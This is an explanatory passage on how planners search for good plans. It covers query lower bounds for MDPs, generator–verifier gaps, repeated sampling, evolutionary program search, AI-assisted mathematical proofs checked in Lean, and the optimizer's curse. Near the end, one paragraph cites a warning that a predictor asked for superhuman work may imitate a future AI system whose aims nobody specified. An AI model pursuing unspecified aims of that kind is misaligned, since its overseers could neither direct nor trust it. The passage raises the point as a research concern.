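*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that some problems require a number of queries that grows exponentially with d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number, even when the features represent the optimal action values perfectly. In the paper's construction, every state offers a huge number of actions whose feature vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so evidence about one action reveals almost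 nothing about the rest. One action is better than the others, but its advantage is large at the start and exponentially small at the last step. The planner receives reward only at that last step, where random noise in the reward hides the difference.

That proof used an exponentially large number of actions, which left open whether problems with fewer actions were easier. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that planning can still require exponentially many queries once the number of actions reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, that threshold is 10 actions. The exponent in this lower bound also grows only with these roots, so the bound is much weaker than the one for the hidden-reward tree.

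They also found cases in which TensorPlan, a planner introduced in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021), needs only a polynomial number of queries. The table combines their results with earlier ones they review.

| What the features represent exactly | Conditions | Worst-case queries |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | Nothing is random; any number of actions | Polynomial |
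| Optimal action values | Only rewards are random; fixed number of actions | Polynomial |
| Optimal action values | Only rewards are random; number of actions grows with d and H | Exponential |
| Optimal action values | Next states are random too; fixed number of actions | Unknown in 2021 |
| Optimal state values | Fixed number of actions | Polynomial |
| Optimal state values | Number of actions grows with d and H | Exponential |
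| Both, in every state | Planner has all the features in advance; any number of actions | Polynomial |
| Both, but only in states the planner can reach | Number of actions grows with d and H | Exponential |

The last two rows differ only in whether the features also fit states that the planner can never visit. If the features fit only the reachable states, the planner must determine which states those are, and that can take a lot of computation.

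A polynomial bound can still exceed the number of possible plans. TensorPlan's bound is a polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps, A the number of actions, and δ the acceptable loss in total reward. With ten features, ten steps, δ = 0.1 and two actions, that quantity is a million, while there are only 1,024 possible action sequences. With ten actions, it is 10^30. For two actions, the guarantee becomes useful at longer horizons, since 2^H eventually outgrows any power of H.

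### What makes search cheap

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives an example that separates the number of trials a search needs from the accuracy of prediction. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Finding the combination blindly takes about fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, finding the combination takes about 500 trials.

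A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10^10 combinations. If the lock reveals only whether it has opened, a thief may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit, the thief needs at most ten trials per dial, or 100 in all. Predictors of the two locks could both be right every time and so score the same on accuracy, but the second would be far more useful because it also predicts whether each digit is correct.

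The partial credit doesn't need to be detailed. If the lock showed only how many dials were right, not which ones, the thief could turn one dial at a time and watch for the number to rise, again with at most 100 trials. But partial credit does have to lead the search toward the solution. Some real locks have false notches that feel like the right setting, and a thief who trusts them gets stuck. The distance score in Singh's two-room experiment was misleading in the same way.

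When actions are continuous and the score is smooth, the planner can improve a plan by following the gradient, which is how the score would change with a small change in each number in the plan. If the predictor is a neural network, the planner can usually calculate the gradient with a few times the computation needed for one prediction. Finding a direction of improvement by random trial and error would be hard in 1,000 dimensions. Gradients don't help where the score is flat, as it is around the small target in Gao and colleagues' proof, and they can lead to a plan that is better than its neighbours but much worse than the best one. For example, a robot that follows the gradient of straight-line distance to a goal can get stuck against a wall with the goal on the other side.

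Separable problems require fewer trials because the planner can solve each part on its own, so the numbers of candidates for the parts are added instead of multiplied. The Bloomington bus problem had about 124,000 possible routes and some 10^68 ways to choose 16 of them. If each route's ridership were independent of the other routes, the planner could simulate every route once and keep the best 16, which would take about eleven and a half days at eight seconds per simulation. But routes share riders and feed passengers to one another, so the 16 best individual routes would probably duplicate each other along the busiest streets.

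Simon argues that many natural and social systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. For such a system, a planner could optimise the parts separately and then use the rest of its budget to adjust how they fit together. How well this works depends on how weak the interactions between parts are.

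Subgoals divide a plan into shorter parts that can be searched separately. A ten-step plan with ten possible actions at each step has 10^10 versions. If the planner has a state that the plan should pass through after five steps, it only has to search 10^5 versions of each half, or 200,000 in total. With a subgoal every two steps, the total drops to 500. Simon compared this to a watchmaker who builds watches from stable sub-assemblies, so that an interruption undoes the work on a few parts instead of the whole watch. But good subgoals are hard to find, and a planner that has to pass through a bad one will find a bad plan or none at all.

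Finally, a planner may be able to read the predictor's rules instead of only running it. Someone who takes the back off the lock can see the right position of each dial and open it on the first try. A route planner that has the road map as a list of junctions and distances can find the shortest route with a standard algorithm, without simulating any complete trips. So it matters whether a predictor comes as readable equations, as source code or as a remote service that only returns answers. But even full access to the rules doesn't always help. A digital lock might store the combination only in scrambled form, using a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a thief who read all of its code would still have to guess.

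### Checking and finding in complexity theory

The scrambled combination is an example of a general problem in computer science. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most researchers believe it doesn't.

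Suppose that nothing is random and that a perfect predictor runs as a fast program. Deciding whether any plan of at most n steps scores above some threshold is then a problem in NP, because running the predictor on a proposed plan gives its score. Some planning problems of this form are as hard as any problem in NP. If P doesn't equal NP, no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, even though checking a plan is easy and the planner can read all of the predictor's code.

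If P equaled NP, a planner that could read the program could, in principle, find such plans in polynomial time. The black-box results earlier in this section would still hold, because they count only queries and allow the planner unlimited computation between them. A thief with infinite computing power but access only to the handle of the ten-dial lock might still need 10^10 tries. Hutter's remark that unlimited computing would make NP-complete problems trivial applies only to problems whose rules are written down.

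Even if P and NP differ, some problems whose answers are easy to check are also easy to solve, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. The distinction between P and NP concerns the hardest inputs of each size, and a problem with very hard worst cases can still be easy in almost all the cases that come up in practice. It also concerns exact answers, while a planner can often settle for a plan that is good enough. Nor does it give the number of candidate plans that must be tried for any particular task.

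The hard cases might be easier than researchers have assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that the worst cases of one standard NP problem take exponential time. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. A valid refutation would mean that those worst cases can be solved faster than expected, but it would not settle whether P equals NP.

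### How hard typical tasks are

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measured how far typical tasks are from the worst case. It computed a complete table of states and outcomes for each of 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games and small maze worlds. In the worst possible deterministic environment with A actions and T steps, a learner must try about half of all A^T action sequences. The 155 environments had 3 to 18 actions and 10 to 200 steps, so trying half of the sequences would be infeasible in most of them.

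In about two thirds of the environments, the planner didn't need deep search. It played optimally by estimating, at each step, the average outcome of each available action if all later actions were random, and then taking the action with the highest average. With ten actions and 100 steps, a planner that used 100 random continuations per estimate would simulate 100,000 continuations in total, compared with 10^100 possible action sequences.

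This method works when a good first move still has a better average score than the alternatives even if later moves are chosen at random. In the earlier warehouse example, a robot that chose at random at the second fork would average 5 points by going right, the same as by going left, so the averages would give it no reason to prefer either direction. If the good branch were worth 12 points instead of 10, the average for going right would be 6, and the robot would correctly go right.

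This property also helped predict which environments were easy to learn. PPO, a popular training algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77% of the environments that had the property and in 29% of those that didn't. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the same simple rule also approximately solved more than half of the environments when they were changed to sometimes repeat the previous action at random.

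The N-chain technically has the property as well. After the right first action, random play reaches the reward with a tiny probability, and after any other action it never does. But with ten steps, the planner would need billions of random continuations to detect the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an effective horizon that combines the number of steps a planner must search exhaustively with the number of random continuations it needs from each endpoint. In most of their environments, it was far shorter than the actual horizon. Unlike earlier measures, it also predicted how much it would help to add rewards for partial progress or use a policy trained beforehand.

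These results probably make typical planning look easier than it is. People design games so that players can make progress, and researchers keep benchmarks on which their algorithms have some success. Laidlaw and colleagues also needed environments small enough to tabulate, so they shortened some of them. Designing a bus network or a new drug may be closer to the worst case.

### Estimating the cost for one task

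The most direct way to estimate p for a particular task is a trial run. The planner draws a few hundred candidates from its generator, predicts their outcomes and counts how many are good. If 4 of 400 are good, p is around 1%, and the coverage formula gives the budget. If none of 300 are good, p is probably below 1%, because at a p of 1%, 300 candidates would include at least one good one 95% of the time. The run can't show how far below 1% p is.

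When good plans are too rare to turn up in a trial run, the planner can sometimes estimate a random plan's chance of success in stages. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten doorways, and 100 of 1,000 random plans get through the first. The planner then starts 1,000 new random attempts from the states those 100 plans reached, and 100 of these get through the second doorway. If the same fraction gets through each later doorway, the chance that a random plan passes all ten is about 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. This estimate takes only 10,000 attempts, but it requires the planner to return to earlier states, which a predictor allows.

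In the same example, a planner that saves its progress at each doorway needs only about ten attempts per doorway, or 100 in total, to get through all ten. If it can't tell when it has passed a doorway, or if the doorways don't lie on the way to the goal, each plan again has a one in ten billion chance of succeeding.

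## Find a source of good candidate plans

If a verifier never makes a mistake, the planner succeeds whenever it tries a good candidate, so its chance of success equals its coverage. A better generator improves coverage by raising p, the chance that a given candidate is good.

A planner needs about 3/p candidates for 95% coverage. If p is one in a million, it needs three million candidates, which would take one processor about nine months to test with the eight-second simulator from the Bloomington bus problem. If p is one in a hundred, it needs 300, which would take 40 minutes. A generator that raises p from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore saves as much time as a simulator 10,000 times faster would.

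The generator doesn't have to improve that much at each step to produce working plans far more often. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 25% chance of being acceptable, the whole plan works about once in a million tries. Raising that chance to 63% makes it work about once in a hundred.

### Random guesses, stored solutions and trained models

Random sampling requires no knowledge of the task. It works when good plans are common, and otherwise it is mainly a baseline for judging other generators.

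A planner that has solved similar tasks before can retrieve an old solution and search near it. In the ten-dimensional version of Gao and colleagues' unit cube of plans, limiting the search to a cube with sides of 0.2 around a stored plan makes the space about ten million times smaller. This raises p by the same factor if the good region lies inside the smaller cube, but reduces p to zero if it lies outside, so it makes sense to use part of the budget to search elsewhere.

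A trained model can adapt what it learned from many past solutions to a task that matches none of them. The simplest way to search with such a model is to sample from it repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, one open model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On a set of programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which were trained on little code, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

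Average coverage over many tasks rises more slowly than the formula for a single task suggests, because the easy tasks are solved first. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts would be

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), integrating from 0 to 1.

Benchmarks often include many tasks that a single attempt is very unlikely to solve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that these tasks can make the average failure rate fall as a power of the number of attempts, n, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. If the average failure rate falls as n^−0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve it.

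Better generators have since made much of this sampling unnecessary. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two OpenAI models on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where an official grader checks each submission. The older model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The newer o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. For a given model, more attempts can quickly stop helping, as they did after eight repairs in the GPT-5.4 nano experiment.

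### Sampling different ideas

Extra attempts at a programming problem often repeat one mistaken idea in slightly different code. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. For most sketches, either nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed. In another test, giving the model just a ten-token description of a correct solution significantly raised its accuracy.

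Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the idea before writing any code.

1. The model writes about three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search".
2. The program forms every subset of at most two observations and asks the model to derive further observations from each subset.
3. The model turns each resulting combination into a strategy in plain English, then writes a second strategy on the assumption that the first is wrong.
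4. It translates each strategy into pseudocode and then into Python.

With five observations, step 2 gives 16 subsets, including the empty one. Many of the observations are false, which does no harm here because hidden tests check the finished programs.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.3% with one try, 55.6% with 200 ordinary samples and 77.0% with 200 samples from PlanSearch. The varied ideas therefore added 21.4 percentage points over ordinary sampling. The 77.0% was also the best PlanSearch score of any model, while the best scores with one try and with ordinary sampling were 41.4% and 60.6%, from two other models. Across the models and search methods that Wang and colleagues tested, the diversity of ideas closely predicted the gain from search.

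In the coverage formula, 200 ordinary samples from one prompt are already independent draws. They can still all fail if the model almost never has the right idea for that problem, because p is then close to zero. PlanSearch changes the prompts, which changes p.

### Improving earlier candidates

When candidates get partial credit, a planner can use the best ones so far to propose new ones. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, does this with short programs. It gives a language model some of the highest-scoring programs so far and prompts it for a better one. It runs the new program, scores the result and adds the program to the pool if it is valid. It evolves several pools separately so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

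The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496. Checking such a set is easy, but the search typically took around a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, evolves whole code files with stronger language models and typically needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Without evolution, repeatedly asking for improvements to the same starting program gave worse results. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reported a record packing of 26 circles in a square after only 150 samples.

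Evolution makes progress when small improvements raise the score. A cap set of 500 points scores higher than one of 496, so a program can learn from the improvement. A lock either opens or stays shut, so all failed attempts score the same and evolution has nothing to select until one succeeds.

### The generator–verifier gap

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a system recognises good answers and how well it produces them. One way to measure it is to let a model judge its own answers, discard the ones it rejects, and see how much the accuracy of the rest improves. Suppose a fraction p of its answers are good, and it accepts a fraction a of the good answers and b of the bad ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

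p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b),

and the gap is this number minus p. If p is 20%, a is 80% and b is 20%, half of the accepted answers are good, so the gap is 30 percentage points. If the model accepts good and bad answers equally often, the gap is zero. It is also zero when p is zero, since there are no good answers to keep.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap this way for several families of language models. Under some methods of judging, the gap grew with pretraining compute. On trivia questions, the models had almost no gap, presumably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

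A model with a gap can improve itself by training on the answers it accepts. In the example, if training raised its accuracy to that of the accepted answers, each round would multiply the odds of a good answer by a/b, or 4. Accuracy would go from 20% to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. In practice, *Mind the Gap* found that the gap closed after two or three rounds and that the models' answers became less diverse. A model that trains on its own judgments learns to produce whatever it accepts, including bad answers it mistakes for good ones, so it rejects fewer answers in the next round.

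An exact external verifier avoids that problem because a is 1 and b is 0. Every accepted answer is good as long as p is above zero, and the gap closes only when the generator has nothing left to learn. But if p is one in a billion, the planner needs about a billion attempts to collect one new training example.

Training on successes can also narrow the range of problems the generator can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single try rises from under 3% to 30%, but with 1,000 tries per problem it now solves only the first, whereas before training it would almost certainly have solved both. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found this pattern in models trained with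 verifiable rewards, which did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with many. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for longer on more varied tasks and found some tasks that it could solve but the base model never did. Whether training widens coverage therefore seems to depend on how long the model trains and on which tasks.

The training can even focus on a single problem. The system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) kept updating an open language model on its own scored attempts, and set what was then a record on a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. This can't improve the generator in general, but that doesn't matter if the planner needs only one excellent answer.

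### Proof checkers before 2026

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, an early proof checker, in 1967, and for decades people supplied the proofs. For example, Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem confirmed a result first proved in 1976.

In principle, a checker and unlimited time are enough to find any proof. A program could write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and submit each one to the checker. But with 100 symbols, there are 10^200 strings of just 100 characters. Even with an exact checker, this search is impractical because p, the probability that a candidate is a valid proof, is far too small.

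OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system with a trained generator. A language model proposed proofs, and the proof checker Lean accepted or rejected them. Each new proof became training data for the next round, so the system could solve harder problems over time. According to *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a forum version of the announcement, this dramatically outperformed searching without further training, using the same amount of computation. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Lean's tactics, built-in procedures that fill in parts of a proof, did most of the proving. One of the showcased proofs was a single call to such a tactic, for which the model had chosen three helpful inequalities. That candidate was short enough to find only because the tactic, a conventional search program, could complete the proof.

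Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (see the section on tree search) combined Lean with a more elaborate search in 2024. By 2026, language models could often find research-level arguments and write them in ordinary mathematical prose, which changed the checker's role.

### How the 2026 proofs came about

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. The company thought at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The proofs were in prose, so experts had to check them.

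By the start of August, OpenAI had solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, along with Lean versions of its results. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve. Without that number, we can't calculate p from the cost per success.

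OpenAI's much larger release in October included the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* very roughly estimates the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about eleven times as much once failures are included, or $1,100 to $11,000.

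These results depended mostly on the generator and less on Lean. The generator needed neither thousands of samples per problem nor an external search program, although a three-hour attempt probably includes a good deal of trial and error. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI was still adding more. For the rest, the model had found its argument before any complete formal check. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

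The results on the Riemann Hypothesis required more guidance from people. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

In August, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had found a new result about these zeros after being asked to work on the hypothesis itself. The paper (Claude, 2026) credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. In Anthropic's published record of the run, the "referees" are other Claude sub-agents, so the search relied on inexact judges. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the result, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

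OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The company's standard procedure produced most of the release, but not this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through it.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge was already working on combining two ideas that fit together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, including the surprising length of a chain of transformations central to the argument. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from a result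 OpenAI announced on October 6 to November 16. The search had a good starting point, an expert choosing the direction, and a model that could fill in very long arguments.

In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts these months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. Both approaches raise p, but expert guidance is much scarcer than computation. The two sets of results don't show how much the guidance mattered, because nobody ran the same model on the same problem without it.

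The checker mattered mainly because it made an enormous proof usable. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No group of referees could have read that in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several independent checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof.

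Comparing the statements matters because a checker only verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of a Lean discussion forum, Joseph Myers describes a formal version of an olympiad problem that had "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order, so a proof of it would not solve the original problem. Checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how a series of bugs found in 2026 led to a checker with its own correctness proof.

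### Choosing what to prove

All these systems worked on problems that people had picked. If a system has to choose its own theorems, an exact checker helps much less, because most valid theorems are worthless. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) generated a formula and checked it by computer. The formula involves the golden ratio, the zeta function and several other famous objects, but it amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

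In their model, the literature contains a fraction α of all valuable theorems. The generator has an exact checker and sees the literature, but isn't told which other theorems are valuable. In the hardest cases, a generator that produces only finitely many worthless theorems can eventually cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while one that produces infinitely many can cover up to 1 − α/2. If α is 20%, these limits are 10% and 90%. Even when there are infinitely many worthless theorems, they can be a tiny share of the output, as few as 1,000 of the first million.

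This result holds in the limit, so it can't be used to estimate how long a real system would take. It does distinguish two jobs that "verifier" can refer to: recognising valid mathematics, which a proof checker can do, and identifying what is worth proving, which a generator has to learn from examples.

### Using the predictor as its own generator

A predictor that models actions as well as outcomes can sometimes propose plans itself. Instead of asking what follows from a plan, the planner asks which plan was probably used, given that things went well. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

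P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success).

Here P(plan) is the proposal distribution. Researchers call this approach planning as inference. When outcomes are numbers instead of successes and failures, they commonly weight each plan by exp(return/β), where a smaller β puts more weight on the plans with the highest returns.

The formula doesn't make the search free. The most direct way to sample from P(plan | success) is to draw plans from the generator and discard the failures, which takes 1/P(success) draws on average. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, compare this with conditioning one step at a time:

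P(next action | success so far leads to success) ∝ P(next action) × V(after that action),

where V is the chance that the generator will succeed if it continues as usual from there. In one of their examples, the generator picks letters at random from a, b and c, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. For strings of 50 letters, discarding complete failures takes about 640 million strings per success. With V, the generator can reject each c as it appears, and needs about 75 letters in total.

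Computing V exactly is usually as hard as the original search, and learned estimates of V have errors that can build up over a long plan. If the estimates lag one step behind, they may give no guidance on the current choice, but they can still show that the previous one was bad. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the generator erase recent steps and try again.

Conditioning on success also doesn't pick the best plan. Suppose a robot uses two routes equally often, and one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 10%. One in six successful runs used the worse route, so a planner that copies successful runs takes it a sixth of the time. Training on the successful runs and conditioning on success again would reduce that to one in 26. If a hidden factor affected the choice of route, comparing the routes' success rates can favour the wrong one, as with the express buses.

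### Lucky successes and missing ones

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a simple way of training a policy. Its network learns from recorded runs to predict each action from recent situations, recent actions and the return, which is the total reward that followed. When a user enters a high desired return, the network outputs the actions that usually came before such a return, without doing any search.

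The method goes wrong when high returns come from luck. Suppose a shortcut earns a warehouse robot 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while the main route always earns 5. Every recorded run with 10 points used the shortcut, so a network asked for 10 points will take the shortcut every time. It will earn 1 point on average, even though it has predicted the records correctly. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses this failure and proposes grouping similar runs and conditioning on each group's average return. This would change the shortcut's label to 1 and leave the main route's at 5.

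A return-conditioned network can also fail when asked for a return that no recorded run achieved. Suppose half of the recorded runs reach the second fork quickly and then take the dead end, and the other half reach it slowly and then take the good branch. No run combines the quick approach with the good branch. Dynamic programming can combine them, because it estimates the value of the second fork regardless of how the robot got there. A return-conditioned network has no example of the combined return, so it may behave unpredictably when asked for it. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method needs nearly deterministic outcomes and enough recorded runs with the desired return. The rarer that return is, the more data the method needs.

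### Asking what an expert would do

People often condition language models on skill instead, by asking what an expert would write. These models respond to the apparent quality of their context. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, wrote worse code after a prompt that contained subtle bugs, even when it was capable of better. Asking for expert work can raise p for the same reason. This works best when the training data shows many experts doing similar tasks and includes their steps as well as their conclusions.

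A model trained to predict people's choices can sometimes choose better than they do. In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a network trained on chess games between players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500 when it always favoured the most likely move. Different weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's move. Favouring the most common move can't help if everyone makes the same mistake, or if hardly anyone would consider the good move.

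Before 2026, every document that claimed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis was wrong. An accurate predictor of how such documents continue would have produced another flawed proof, even if the prompt named a distinguished mathematician as the author. Specifying that the proof is correct would rule those documents out, but leave the predictor with no examples to imitate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns that if someone asks for work well beyond what any human has done, the most plausible author may be a future AI system. The predictor would then be imitating a system whose aims nobody has specified.

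## Decide how many candidates to rank when predictions are imperfect

When the score is imperfect, ranking more candidates can lead to a worse plan, because the planner may overrate a bad candidate and choose it over a good one. This can't happen with a perfect score, since the planner switches to a new candidate only if it is better. The number of candidates to rank therefore depends on the kinds of errors in the score.

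### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the transit department has N timetables that would all carry exactly 20,000 passengers a day. Its forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1,000. Each forecast is right on average, but the department picks the highest one, which usually has a large positive error. With five timetables, the highest forecast averages about 21,160.

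For large N, the chance that a single error exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/(2σ²)), ignoring a factor that changes more slowly. About N · exp(−t²/(2σ²)) of the errors therefore exceed t. That number falls to one at

t = σ√(2 ln N),

so the largest error is usually near this value. For N = 9,000, the number of candidates that Gao and colleagues' planner tests each time it plans, the formula gives 4.3σ. It runs a little high, and the exact average is about 3.8σ. The overestimate grows slowly with N: quadrupling the number of candidates to 36,000 raises the formula's value only to 4.6σ.

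James Smith and Robert Winkler called this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest forecast is at least as high as the highest of the average forecasts. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed. The same bias arises when a robot uses a learned value function to choose actions (see the next section).

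An overrated winner can still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the curse in randomised experiments, separates the overestimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. With five identical timetables, the department will get about 1,160 fewer passengers than expected, but its regret is zero because no other timetable would have done better.

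Now suppose the true ridership of the timetables also varies, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The highest of 100 forecasts will be about 3,550 passengers above the average. Half of that is error, so the department gains about 1,770 passengers over a random timetable. If the errors were three times as large, the highest forecast would be about 7,900 above the average, but the department would gain only a tenth of that, about 790 passengers.

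In both cases, ranking more timetables still improves the department's final timetable, though by less than forecast. The curse alone is therefore a reason to distrust the winning forecast, but not to rank fewer candidates. Ranking more candidates starts to do harm when scores are less reliable for bad plans than for good ones.

### Errors that cancel

Some prediction errors don't affect the planner's choice. To see which, let b be the best candidate and c the one that the planner chooses, with true values v_b and v_c and errors e_b and e_c. The planner chose c because its score was at least as high:

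v_c + e_c ≥ v_b + e_b, so v_b − v_c ≤ e_c − e_b.

The left side of the second inequality is the regret. Any error that b and c share cancels on the right, so only differences between their errors can cause regret.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, turn this into a bound. They assume that the errors average zero, don't depend on the true values, and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference e_c − e_b is at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the N errors. On average, neither of these is more than σ√(2 ln N) from zero, so

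average regret ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N).

At N = 9,000, the bound is 8.5σ. It could be halved, because e_b averages zero under the same assumptions. Errors shared by all candidates cancel, so σ only needs to measure the part of the error that varies between them. In one set of simulated robot tasks, Jia and colleagues found that about half of the squared error was shared by all the candidates for a task.

The bound also assumes that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the predictor's errors. The cross-entropy method violates this assumption because it resamples around its highest-scoring candidates, so each round can move further toward plans that the predictor overrates.

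*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a formula to forecast how well different ways of using a sampling budget would work, then picks the one with the best forecast. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the chosen option was on average only 0.54 points worse than the best one. Most of the error came from a difference in difficulty between the calibration and test tasks, which shifted all the forecasts together and so cancelled when the options were compared.

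### A ceiling for accept-or-reject verifiers

Many verifiers, such as unit tests, only accept or reject a candidate. Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The planner draws N candidates and submits one at random from those accepted.

By the previous section's formula for a model that judges its own answers, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

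τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

This share limits the planner's chance of success, because the planner can't tell one accepted candidate from another. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct candidate equals this share times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates.

If p = 0.01, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and only 1% of wrong ones. But wrong candidates are 99 times as common, so the ceiling is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%.

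| Candidates drawn | Coverage | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 48% |

With ten candidates, the verifier will probably reject all the wrong ones, so its mistakes hardly matter. With 1,000, the candidates almost always include a correct one, but the planner still submits a wrong one more than half the time.

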